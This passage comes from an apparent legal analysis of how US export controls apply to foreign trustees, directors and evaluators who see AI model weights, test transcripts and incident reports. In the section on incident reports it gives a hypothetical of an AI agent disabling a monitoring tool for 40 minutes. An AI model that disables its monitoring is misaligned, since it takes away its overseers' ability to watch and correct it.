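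The first step may have been meant to make the second easier, because if the controlled item is "the model", a person who uses it seems to receive something even though she never sees the weights. But under the definition, a release depends on whether technology or source code reaches her, not on whether she benefits from the item. The letter did not identify any item whose development, production or use required the models, so it left open what technology a user was supposed to receive.

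Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS wanted to stop particular outputs, such as working code for cyberattacks, and was not claiming power over AI models in general. This reading fits the EAR more easily, because the user does receive an answer. But it would justify controls on certain answers more easily than a ban on every prompt. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers.

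The best argument for treating access itself as a release is that it allows distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers to a very large number of questions. The new model can acquire many of the original's abilities even though its makers never see the original's weights. The Harvard Law Review essay notes Anthropic's warning that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities this way. On this view, unlimited prompting gives a foreign competitor much of what it would gain by stealing the weights.

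The argument is serious as a security concern, but it has two weaknesses as an interpretation of the regulation. First, distillation produces new weights that imitate the original model's behavior, so it need not reveal the original's weights or code. Second, any one prompt creates at most the possibility of distillation, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

The argument also fits overseers poorly, because distillation takes a very large number of queries. A trustee might send a hundred in an afternoon. An evaluator who runs automated tests might send many thousands, so her access deserves more care. The company can cap her queries, log them and forbid her by contract to train a model on the answers. These measures would address most of the security concern, though they would not settle the legal question.

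Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, gave the courts a chance to settle the matter when it sued over the June letter. Its case relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, still considered the law unsettled in July, after the models had returned to service.

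The regulatory text and BIS's past statements better support the view that prompting a hosted model is not an export of the model. For the British trustee, the dispute may make no practical difference. Even if prompting were an export to the United Kingdom, the company would need a license only if some rule or order required one, and no entry on the control list now covers model weights as such. The dispute matters when a license requirement applies to the model, whether because of the destination, the recipient or a letter to the company. A company that has received such a letter should get a license or a written answer from BIS before letting foreign overseers prompt the model, rather than rely on its own legal theory.

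### What the November 2026 rule changed

The rule that BIS published on November 19, 2026 regulates one form of remote access, the remote use of chips, so it does not resolve the dispute in Commerce's favor. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the aim was to prevent people from getting around restrictions on advanced chips and servers by using data centers in third countries.

Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent time on the same chips in a country such as Malaysia. The new section 744.24 restricts this by controlling the supply of the chips. As Morrison Foerster explains, an exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced computing items will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.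 Computing power is significant if a data center, or several working together as one, exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip capacity.

The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data center in Malaysia first serves local customers and later rents enough capacity to a Chinese company, the change of use can require a license. Data centers that already served such companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions".

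This last provision comes close to regulating a service, which weakens any claim that remote use is always outside BIS's reach. Wiley's alert concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position on remote access but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made contestable assertions in the rule about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful.

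None of this by itself makes prompting a model an export. Section 744.24 controls chips, servers and related software and technology. Requiring a license for chips in a data center does not mean that a model running on them has been released to everyone who uses it. The section's test also depends on where a corporate customer has its headquarters, while the deemed-export rule depends on an individual's citizenship or residency, so a British trustee who prompts a model in San Francisco is not the kind of customer Section 744.24 describes.

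The rule could apply to an outside evaluator whose employer has a Chinese parent company and rents a very large cluster of chips to run its tests. The data center and its chip suppliers would then have to consider section 744.24, even if the evaluator were American.

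## Check whether model weights are controlled after the repeal of the 2025 rule

If the planned access would transfer or reveal model weights, counsel must next work out how the EAR classify them. For 22 months, ECCN 4E091 on the control list covered the weights of the largest unpublished models. BIS removed that entry on November 19, 2026, so most weights are now probably EAR99 and usually need no license.

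The old entry still matters because a company that shared weights with a foreign overseer before the repeal may have needed a license. The entry is also the best evidence of how BIS would write such a control again, and its restrictions were much looser for a company's employees than for its overseers.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091 for the "parameters", or weights, of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). The count included fine-tuning and other later training but not data collection and curation.

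BIS controlled weights because someone who has them can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and because a single leaked copy can spread anywhere. It used the amount of computation as a rough measure of what a model can do. It left smaller models uncontrolled because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

Published weights were outside the entry, however large the model. So were models that a developer built on published weights, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanation of the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulatory text is what binds.)

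The threshold could also "float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* put it, because the entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. If matching that model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would not have been covered. A company could make this comparison itself, using government guidance, or ask BIS to classify the model.

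### How to count the operations

The technical notes to the entry included a worked example for a simple model. When the model processes one piece of training data, it multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The estimate is therefore:

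operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Two examples fall on either side of the threshold:

- **One trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:** 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26. The entry covered this model, unless the best published model had raised the threshold.
- **400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:** 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25. The entry did not cover this model, which used about a third of the threshold amount.

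The formula assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token, but many large models use only some of them. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters for each token, the total would fall to about 1.2 × 10^25, well below the threshold.

Training on another model's output could instead push a model above the threshold. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations that produced the data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations that trained it. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model got a fifth of its training text from the unpublished trillion-parameter model. Its total would be at least 3.6 × 10^25 + 1.2 × 10^26 = 1.56 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. A company reviewing its past disclosures will need figures from its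 training team, because a model's size alone does not determine its classification.

### Where a license was necessary

The entry required a license for every destination. BIS treated 18 foreign destinations more favorably: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. In its explanation, BIS described a presumption of approval for applications to send weights to these places and a presumption of denial for everywhere else. The regulatory text contained only the presumption of denial, which it applied to end users with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the listed places.

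License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) let a company send weights to some recipients without applying for a license. The recipient had to be an entity headquartered in a listed place, or with its ultimate parent there, and it could not be located in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. It also had to store the weights in a facility that met strict security standards, so a trustee in London could not have kept them on a laptop at home. According to the archived text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the standards included a windowless server area and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response.

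BIS wrote the exception for organizations. An individual overseer, such as a trustee, has no headquarters, so it was unclear whether she was an eligible recipient. If she viewed the weights only at the company's secure facility in San Francisco, the company could have argued that it had met the purpose of the exception, but it would have needed BIS's confirmation to be sure.

Under section 734.9(l), the control also applied to weights that foreign companies trained abroad on certain advanced chips or servers that were themselves subject to the EAR. Chips made with US technology can be subject to the EAR wherever they are made, so a London laboratory that trained its model on US-designed chips would generally have needed authorization to send the weights to an evaluator in India.

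BIS wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on access through user applications and APIs, so a foreign evaluator could keep prompting a covered model. Commerce took the opposite approach 17 months later in its letter to Anthropic.

### The exclusion for permanent employees

A worldwide license requirement for weights would have affected every AI company with foreign researchers, so BIS excluded deemed exports and deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of entities whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in the United States or a listed place. National Law Review reported the exclusion in the same terms. BIS's explanation used the broader phrase "persons employed by" such entities, but a company could safely rely only on the narrower regulatory text.

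The exclusion did not depend on nationality, so a company could have shown its weights to a staff researcher from China without a license but would have needed authorization to show them to a British trustee. A separate antiterrorism control still applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea. The exclusion suggests that BIS believed showing weights to a foreign person in the United States could be a deemed export, since otherwise there would have been nothing to exclude.

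For the meaning of the term, the rule referred to the definition of "permanent and regular employee" in BIS's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports*. There are two ways to meet it:

1. **Direct employment.** The entity employs the person for at least a year.
2. **Contract work.** The person has a long-term contract and works at the entity's facilities or at places it assigns. She works under its direction and control, so that it decides her schedule and duties. She works for it full time and exclusively, and she signs a nondisclosure certification.

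A staffing agency that supplies a contract worker must have no other role in her work. The table applies the definition to five kinds of overseer, treating the AI company as the employer.

| Overseer | Direct employment | Contract work | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee who visits four times a year | No, because she holds an appointment and has no job at the company | No, because she works part time and sets her own schedule | Not excluded from the license requirement |
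| Non-executive director with a three-year term | Weak argument, because the term is long enough but she supervises the managers and does not work for them | No, because she works part time and may sit on other boards | Not excluded |
| Advisor paid for two days a month | Probably not | No, because she works part time and has other clients | Not excluded |
| Advisor who works only for the company, full time, for two years | Yes, if the company hires her as an employee | Yes, if the company directs her work | Excluded, but she is hardly independent |
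| Evaluator on the staff of an outside institute | No, because the institute employs her | No, because the institute directs her work | Not excluded, unless her own employer counts |

The condition on direction and control would have excluded overseers who were independent of management, such as a contractor who set her own agenda. Most overseers would have failed the definition even without that condition, because they work part time and have other commitments. For example, a trustee who came in only four times a year would not have qualified, even if she followed every instruction from the chief executive.

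Independence would have mattered most for an evaluator who spent a year at the company under a full-time contract. She would not have met the definition if she decided which tests to run and when. Letting the company decide would have allowed her to see the weights without a license, but it would have given outsiders less reason to trust her findings.

The last row of the table depends on the fact that the exclusion did not state that the employer had to be the company releasing the weights. Read literally, it covered a full-time researcher from a British testing institute who viewed the weights in San Francisco, because her employer was headquartered in the United Kingdom. On that reading, a trust could also have hired a full-time investigator who answered to the trustees and was independent of the company's managers.

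However, the same reading would have covered a trustee whose main job was teaching chemistry at a British university, which BIS is unlikely to have intended. Elsewhere in section 734.20, the permanent employee is always an employee of the entity that makes the release, which supports a narrower reading limited to the company's own staff. BIS never enforced the rule, so the question remained open.

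### How BIS repealed the rule

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, although BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said they could use some of the new license exceptions immediately.

On May 13, two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. Commerce also planned to publish a formal rescission and a replacement.

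The formal rescission took another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on February 26, 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind only "portions" of the 2025 rule. BIS withdrew the draft on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The rule that removed ECCN 4E091 appeared in the Federal Register on November 19, 2026 (91 FR 74970) and took effect that day.

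### What companies could rely on in between

Lawyers disagreed about which rules applied after the May 2025 announcement. Kirkland & Ellis advised that month that the rules from before the AI Diffusion Rule remained in effect because Commerce was rescinding that rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished repealing it.

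GAO has the better argument. A press release does not amend the Code of Federal Regulations, and Commerce told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code until the rulemaking was complete. The entry for model weights was therefore still part of the regulations, even though BIS was not enforcing it.

GAO also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO replied that a blanket decision not to enforce the rule changed companies' rights and obligations in practice, citing Commerce's own prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had not submitted the announcement to Congress. GAO's opinion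 does not bind the courts, but it weakened any claim that the announcement had lawfully suspended the license requirement.

A company could reasonably expect that BIS would not pursue it while the policy lasted. It could not assume that its disclosures were lawful. Pillsbury warned of two risks in particular:

- **A later case.** The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. If a company sent covered weights to a trustee in London on September 1, 2025, without a license or a valid exception, the risk would last until September 2030. The company could argue that it had relied on Commerce's announcement.
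- **Later dealings with the same copy.** General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids people to deal in an item when they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Someone who knew how the London copy got there could therefore face a separate problem by storing it or passing it on.

The license exceptions were uncertain too. If the AI Diffusion Rule was still in force, so was License Exception AIA, but a company that used it was relying on a rule that Commerce had disowned. Morrison Foerster recalls that it was unclear which parts of the rule remained valid. The safest course was to meet the exception's conditions anyway and keep a record of doing so.

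Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic during this period. If Anthropic had used enough computation to train the two models, ECCN 4E091 may still have formally covered their weights.

An enforcement case over past disclosures is less likely after the November 2026 rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That statement describes BIS's practice and does not by itself excuse earlier violations. A company that shared weights with foreign overseers between May 15, 2025, and November 18, 2026, should still record who received them, where, and whether the model was above the threshold.

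### What the November rule kept

Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several license exceptions, but keeping two parts. The first is License Exception ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing), which lets companies send advanced chips to certain private businesses that develop, produce or store them. The second is the worldwide reach of the rule that makes some foreign-made chips and computers subject to the EAR.

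Neither License Exception ACM nor the surviving rule on foreign-made items controls model weights. ACM was never available for ECCN 4E091, and the surviving rule is separate from section 734.9(l), which covered foreign-made weights. That section applied only to items in ECCN 4E091, so without that entry it controls nothing.

The new rule is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while BIS collects comments. The comment period closes on January 19, 2027. In a comment, an AI company could ask BIS to confirm how unpublished weights are now classified. It could also ask that any future exclusion for employees extend to directors, trustees and evaluators who accept the same confidentiality duties.

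### How weights are classified now

Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR if they count as technology or software. Without ECCN 4E091, the weights of a general-purpose model are probably EAR99, since BIS would have had little reason to create that entry if another one already covered the same weights.

If a company trains a model only to design a product on the control list, the model's weights might count as technology for developing that product. Counsel should compare the model with the product's entry on the list before treating the weights as EAR99.

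The next table covers the invented five-member trust again. The company wants to give each member access to the unpublished weights of the trillion-parameter model, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The table assumes the weights are now EAR99, no member has ties to a restricted organization, and BIS has not sent the company a letter.

| Member | Under ECCN 4E091 | Since the repeal |
|---|---|---|
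| A, a US citizen in New York | No export | No export |
| B, a British citizen with a green card, in California | No export | No export |
| C, a Canadian citizen in Toronto | License necessary, unless License Exception AIA applied | Export to Canada, no license necessary |
| D, a dual US and French citizen in Paris | License necessary, unless License Exception AIA applied | Export to France, no license necessary |
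| E, an Indian citizen who later gained permanent residency in Singapore, in the United States on a visa | License necessary, and BIS would probably have refused it | Deemed export to Singapore at most, no license necessary |

The repeal matters most for E. The November rule's new license requirement for Singapore does not affect her access to the weights, because it covers advanced chips and related software and technology. On the same assumptions, even a Chinese citizen could now view the weights in San Francisco without a license. A company may have good security reasons to refuse access, but the control list is no longer a reason to do so.

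Exporting EAR99 items to some destinations still requires a license. US embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea extend well beyond the control list, and the restrictions on Russia and Belarus also cover many unlisted items. These regimes differ in how they treat a disclosure inside the United States, and Treasury Department sanctions may also apply. Counsel should check the rules for a country before anyone shows weights to one of its citizens, even in the United States.

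The restrictions on end users and end uses also still apply after the repeal. For example, the company may need a license to send weights to an evaluator's employer in London if the employer is on the Entity List.

A copy sent abroad also remains subject to US reexport rules. If C receives the weights in Toronto today and BIS later controls them again, she may need a license to pass them to a colleague in another country, even though the original export needed none.

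## Classify the other material an overseer may see

An oversight file can contain material that is more tightly controlled than the weights. Member E of the invented trust, whose country under the EAR is Singapore, could probably examine the weights in San Francisco without a license, but she might need one to read a transcript of the model explaining how to produce a listed pathogen.

Counsel should therefore classify each document by its subject, and take appendices separately. The table lists the usual contents of an oversight file.

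| Material | Control that could apply | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Usually EAR99, but possibly the entries for chip software (3D001, 4D090) or encryption software (5D002) | Is it software for developing or producing a listed chip or computer, or does it contain the company's own encryption? |
| Architecture and training notes | Usually EAR99 | Is the model itself a tool for developing a listed product? |
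| Security plan | Encryption technology (5E002) | Does it give the unpublished design of an encryption system, or a working password? |
| Chip and data-center details | Chip and computer technology (3E001, 4E001) | Would a reader learn how to develop or produce the hardware, or only what the company owns? |
| Biological and chemical test results | Technology for listed pathogens, toxins and chemicals (1E001, 1E350, 1E351) | Do they contain information required to produce or dispose of a listed item? |
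| Cyber test results | Intrusion-software controls (4D004, 4E001) | Do they explain how to develop intrusion software, or include a tool for generating, controlling or delivering it? |
| Transcripts of harmful outputs | Any control on the subject, including the rules on weapons and nuclear technology | Would the answer be controlled if an employee had written it? |
| Incident reports | The controls on whatever is attached | Do the logs, code or transcripts contain controlled technology? |

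Training code and architecture notes are not on the control list just because they may be the company's most valuable secrets. Code also doesn't count as software for developing or producing a listed chip just because it runs on one.

BIS can quickly change whether an unlisted technology is EAR99. As eCFR's *Regional stability* explains, a temporary series of entries, 0A521 to 0E521, covers emerging technologies that are not listed elsewhere. An item in the series becomes EAR99 after a year unless BIS moves it to another entry or extends its classification. Counsel should check the current list of these items, in supplement no. 5 to part 774, before treating unpublished training methods as EAR99.

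### What makes information "required"

Most technology entries depend on the word "required". The EAR control technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, under the General Technology Note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Technology and Software Notes*. Section 772.1 limits the term to the portion of technology "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

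The definition gives the example of a product that BIS controls only if it operates at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 megahertz with techniques A, B and C, and can reach 400 by adding D and E. Only D and E are required technology, even though the manufacturer uses all five.

A test score is like a report that the product reached 450 megahertz. The reader learns that someone succeeded but not how, so she has neither technique D nor technique E. She learns even less from a risk rating. A working protocol may contain both techniques, along with plenty of ordinary, uncontrolled material.

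Pathogens are harder to fit into this scheme because the list names them without setting a performance level. For these entries, a note to the definition treats information peculiar to making the listed item as "required", however insignificant it is. General advice on keeping a laboratory sterile applies to almost any organism, so it is not peculiar to a listed one. A small adjustment that matters only for the listed organism may be controlled, even if it takes one line to describe. Required technology stays controlled under the General Technology Note even if it can also be used for a less strictly controlled product.

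The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS counts technology as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities, unless the entry says otherwise. Instructions that only explain how to operate a listed machine therefore do not normally qualify, but counsel should still read the entry, since some entries name a single activity.

### One biology finding in three versions

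Suppose the company's tests show that its model can substantially help someone produce a listed pathogen. The company could report this to its trustees in three ways. The last two columns assume that the reader is in San Francisco and that no special order applies.

| Version | Level of detail | Likely classification | British trustee | E (Singapore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A risk level and the share of attempts that succeeded | Not technology | No license | No license |
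| Summary of methods | How testers set the tasks, how experts graded them, and which broad stages the model helped with | Usually not controlled, once an expert has checked it | No license | No license |
| Full transcript | Every question and answer, with working steps and the graders' corrections | Possibly controlled technology | No license for most listed pathogens | License probably necessary |

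Classifying the summary takes the most judgment. The summary can show that the model helped at a late stage of the work without including anything a reader could use in a laboratory. But if it explains which change made a failed attempt succeed, it may contain the part of the method that is "required". A biologist should check for such explanations, because a lawyer is unlikely to recognize them.

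The model's instructions in the transcript may be wrong, and instructions that could never work are hard to describe as required for production. However, the company would usually have to run the experiment to prove that they fail, and an answer with one mistake may still contain several correct steps. It is therefore safer to treat a detailed transcript as controlled until an expert has reviewed it.

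The graders' notes may be more sensitive than the model's answers. Someone who reads only the transcript has to guess which steps are right, but an expert's corrections show them. An answer key that contains a correct protocol may be controlled even if the model failed every question. The company should classify the key and the notes separately from the transcript.

The difference between the British trustee and E comes from the country rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, part 742 of the EAR. Technology for producing or disposing of most listed pathogens and toxins needs a license for every destination except members of the Australia Group, an arrangement among governments to control chemical and biological items. The group includes the United Kingdom but not Singapore. For two toxins, this technology needs a license for all destinations, so the British trustee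 would need one too.

The chemical rules are similar, but they also cover production facilities. Technology for producing or disposing of listed precursors (chemicals used to make chemical weapons) needs a license for countries outside the Australia Group. So does certain technology for facilities that make these precursors, including overall plant design, training of personnel and "consultation on specific problems". A transcript in which a model diagnoses a fault in such a plant resembles that kind of consultation, even if it contains no mention of weapons.

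An evaluator may also receive controlled software. Some tests measure whether a model can operate laboratory equipment, and the list covers software for certain DNA synthesizers that can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. The deemed-export rule does not apply if the company gives her only object code and the code stays in the United States, but if the company sends her the program in Singapore, it needs to check whether it needs a license.

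### Cyber tests, security plans and incident reports

The EAR defines "intrusion software" as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to extract or alter data or run outside instructions. The entries cover tools specially designed to generate, control or deliver intrusion software (4A005 and 4D004) and technology for developing it (4E001), but they do not list intrusion software itself.

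The export control entries may not cover a finished exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw, even though they cover an explanation of how to write it. It is risky for a company to rely too heavily on this distinction, because readable source code with comments can also teach the method. Neither a success rate on a hacking test nor a statement that the model found 12 flaws in a browser is controlled.

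The technology control excludes vulnerability disclosure, which covers identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analyzing it with them to resolve it. If the model finds a flaw in a browser, the company can use this exclusion to send the details to the browser's maker in another country.

The carve-out fits a trustee badly because she is checking whether the company handled the discovery responsibly, not repairing the browser. If the details amount to technology for developing intrusion software, the company cannot assume that the carve-out still applies when it forwards the same email to her. National-security controls on this technology cover most countries, including Singapore, so E would need a license or an exception. The British trustee probably would not, because the license requirement exempts the United Kingdom. Either trustee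 can usually do her job with the date of discovery, the severity of the flaw and the date the company told the browser's maker.

A parallel carve-out for cyber incident response covers exchanging necessary information with people responsible for remediation. A non-executive director coordinating the response to a break-in has a good argument that she qualifies, but a trustee who reviews the incident six months later does not have one.

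Incident reports are often harmless until someone attaches the evidence. The sentence "An agent disabled a monitoring tool for 40 minutes" only describes conduct, but the attached log might include the commands that defeated the tool. The log might also contain the answer to a chemistry question that was part of the incident. Counsel should classify the report and the log separately.

Encryption is the usual export-control concern in a security plan. A statement that the company encrypts its weights with a published standard does not disclose controlled technology, but the detailed design of an unpublished encryption module might. The module's source code might fall under 5D002. Most of the rest of a plan, such as guard schedules and room-access rules, is confidential for reasons unrelated to export law. Any password in the plan needs the separate analysis for access information.

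### Chip technology and the five-country rule

Most of the hardware information an overseer needs is not chip technology. The number of chips in a data center, their cost and their power use do not explain how to develop or produce a chip. If the company designs its own chips, any circuit layouts or unpublished performance simulations in the file may count as chip technology.

In Morrison Foerster's reading, the November 2026 license requirement for advanced chips bound for Singapore and four other countries also covers related software and technology. The company therefore has to check whether it needs a license before emailing controlled chip technology to anyone in Singapore, regardless of the recipient's nationality.

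Showing the same technology to E in San Francisco probably does not require a license under this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed the new requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii). In the June 2026 text on eCFR, paragraph (a)(6)(iv) exempts deemed exports and deemed reexports from paragraphs (i) to (iii). The November rule amended this section, so counsel should confirm that the exemption is still there before relying on it. If it is, the rule restricts shipments to the five countries but not disclosures in the United States to their nationals.

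The rule's exclusion for US-headquartered buyers might help an American company send chip technology to its own office in Singapore, if it meets the reporting conditions. The exclusion is unlikely to help the company send that technology to a trustee at her home in Singapore, because an individual has no headquarters.

Three other points limit the exemption for deemed exports:

- **Antiterrorism controls.** The exemption removes only the regional-stability requirement. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), BIS explained that separate antiterrorism controls still required a license for people from Iran, North Korea and Syria.
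- **The newest manufacturing methods.** A separate provision, section 742.6(a)(10), covers technology for an advanced transistor design known as GAAFET, among other things. Its exemption generally leaves out people from Country Groups D:1 and D:5, which include China. It has a clause for employees and contractors who already worked for affected companies on September 6, 2024, but a trustee would have difficulty claiming to be either, and for GAAFET technology the clause does not cover people from those two groups.
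- **Other reasons for control.** The same chip may be on the list for national-security reasons, to which the exemption does not apply.

BIS wrote in the 2022 FAQs that a foreign person who lawfully received technology before a new entry took effect needs no new license for it. She does need one before receiving different technology, even under the same entry. If E read the company's chip plans in 2024 and BIS controlled them in 2027, she would need no new license for those plans but might need one for the next revision.

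### Weapons and nuclear information outside the EAR

Before classifying a dangerous transcript under the EAR, counsel should check whether another agency controls it. The ITAR cover technical data, which broadly means information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair or modify a defense article. The definition excludes basic descriptions of what a system does and general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

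A model's help with a missile guidance problem may be technical data, but a report that the model "gave useful help" is not. The ITAR can also cover biology, because the US Munitions List includes biological agents modified to increase their capacity to cause casualties. A transcript about an ordinary listed pathogen and one about a weaponized version could therefore fall under different agencies' jurisdiction.

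Sharing technical data with any foreign person generally requires State Department approval or an exemption, so the British trustee loses the advantage she had under the EAR's biological entries.

Nuclear information can fall under more than one set of rules. BIS controls technology for dual-use items on its Nuclear Referral List. Depending on the item, part 742 requires a license either for all countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group or for a shorter list that includes China. The Energy Department's regulations at 10 CFR part 810 cover technology for activities such as enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, including disclosures to foreign nationals inside the United States. Part 810 applies only to information that would assist one of those activities, so it would not cover a score on a nuclear physics examination.

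The third set applies to Americans as well. The Atomic Energy Act treats information on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. The government has long maintained that this category includes information private people work out for themselves. If a model produced a credible design detail, member A's US citizenship would not be enough to let her read it. The company should stop circulating the transcript and contact the Energy Department.

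### Published information and what a system card frees

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology is "published", and so not subject to the EAR, once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. A page on an open website qualifies. Encryption software must meet additional conditions.

System cards are reports in which AI developers describe a new model's abilities and test results. Once the company posts a system card without restrictions, any overseer may read it under the EAR, whatever her nationality or location. A trustee may also discuss its contents with the company's engineers, as long as their answers do not include unpublished technology.

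The exclusion does not cover the material behind the card. If the company publishes that its model completed 7 of 20 biology tasks, the tasks and the answers remain unpublished. The exclusion also does not cover an unredacted version that the company keeps for its board.

The exclusion also applies only once material is published, but a trustee who is supposed to advise on a release has to read the system card while it is still a draft. This rarely causes trouble in practice, since the conclusions a company is willing to publish are usually not technology in the first place. Counsel should focus on the passages the company has decided to cut before publication.

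A company could in theory release a transcript from export controls, and so share it with its overseers, by posting it online. If the transcript contained a working protocol, this would give everyone the information that the control exists to restrict. Posting it also might not work under the ITAR. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, information can meet the EAR's broad test for publication and still fail the ITAR test for "public domain", which depends on specific channels such as bookshops and libraries.

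The fundamental research exclusion in section 734.8 can apply before publication. It covers technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. A university evaluator who is free to publish all her results can discuss them with foreign colleagues while she is still writing.

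Research under many evaluation contracts would not qualify for the fundamental research exclusion. If the AI company can veto publication or delete results it finds embarrassing, the evaluator is not free to publish. A short review does not defeat the exclusion if its only purpose is to protect patent rights or the company's own confidential information. Even then, the exclusion covers only the results of the research, so unpublished technology that the company supplies for the tests remains subject to the EAR.

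The biology transcript is unlikely to qualify for the exclusion. The company ordered the test to inform a release decision and does not intend to publish the answers. If the evaluator agreed to keep the answers secret because they are dangerous, that was sensible, but it also puts them outside the exclusion.

### Whether a model's outputs can be controlled technology

The previous sections treated transcripts as documents, but some lawyers argue more broadly that a model's answer can be controlled technology as soon as the model produces it. Just Security reasons that both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by its content, regardless of who produced it. A schematic for a guidance system is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a model drew it.

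Experiments by the Law Reform Institute and an ITAR specialist support the premise. They tested public models from four leading US developers on several categories of defense articles, and every model produced information that would likely count as technical data in at least one category. The testers asked only straightforward questions and did not try to get around safeguards. They did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests are better evidence that models produce this kind of information than that the information is correct.

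Models learn largely from public text, and an answer that repeats a textbook repeats published information. Just Security accepts this for many answers but not all, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contains. Public access to the model doesn't make an answer published either, since the company sends the answer to a single user.

The second point is convincing, but the first needs qualifying. Section 734.7 has no rule that published facts become unpublished when someone arranges them. If every step in a transcript appears in open literature and the model only ordered them, the company has a fair argument for the exclusion. The argument is weak if the model also supplied a missing step or identified which of several conflicting sources was right. An expert can settle much of this by searching the literature for each important step.

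The theory is very hard to apply to a public chatbot. An expert can take hours to classify technical information, while a model answers in seconds. The company often does not know the user's nationality or true location. Just Security still concludes that the company is probably the exporter, and notes that civil liability is strict, so being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse the company.

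The Harvard Law Review essay credits Rozenshtein with suggesting that a model's individual outputs might be technology. This theory would avoid the argument over whether there has been a release, because the user plainly receives each answer. But Commerce could not easily use it to justify a ban on a whole model. An answer that nobody has requested does not exist yet, so a ban would still rest on potential access, which BIS does not count as a release.

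Those difficulties mostly disappear when a company gives a saved transcript to a trustee. The answer already exists, the company knows who will read it and has time to classify it, and its own experts may have marked it as dangerous. A company that considers the theory unworkable for millions of customers should still apply it to the transcripts it gives a trustee.

A live session lies between the two. An outside evaluator who tests a model without safeguards may receive a controlled answer before anyone at the company has seen it. Just Security identifies the same risk for foreign employees who use internal models, and recommends technology control plans with logging and screening. The risk is greater for an evaluator whose task is to ask about listed pathogens, because a controlled answer is what she is looking for. If she is E, the company should determine whether it needs a license for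 that subject before the session begins.

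## Check for an order addressed to one company, as Anthropic received in June 2026

BIS can require a license for a model that is not on the control list by sending an "is-informed" letter to the company that makes it. Counsel therefore cannot rely on an EAR99 classification until they know whether the company has received one. The first known letter to cover an AI model went to Anthropic in June 2026. Commerce was worried about foreign military intelligence, but the letter's terms also covered foreign trustees and outside evaluators.

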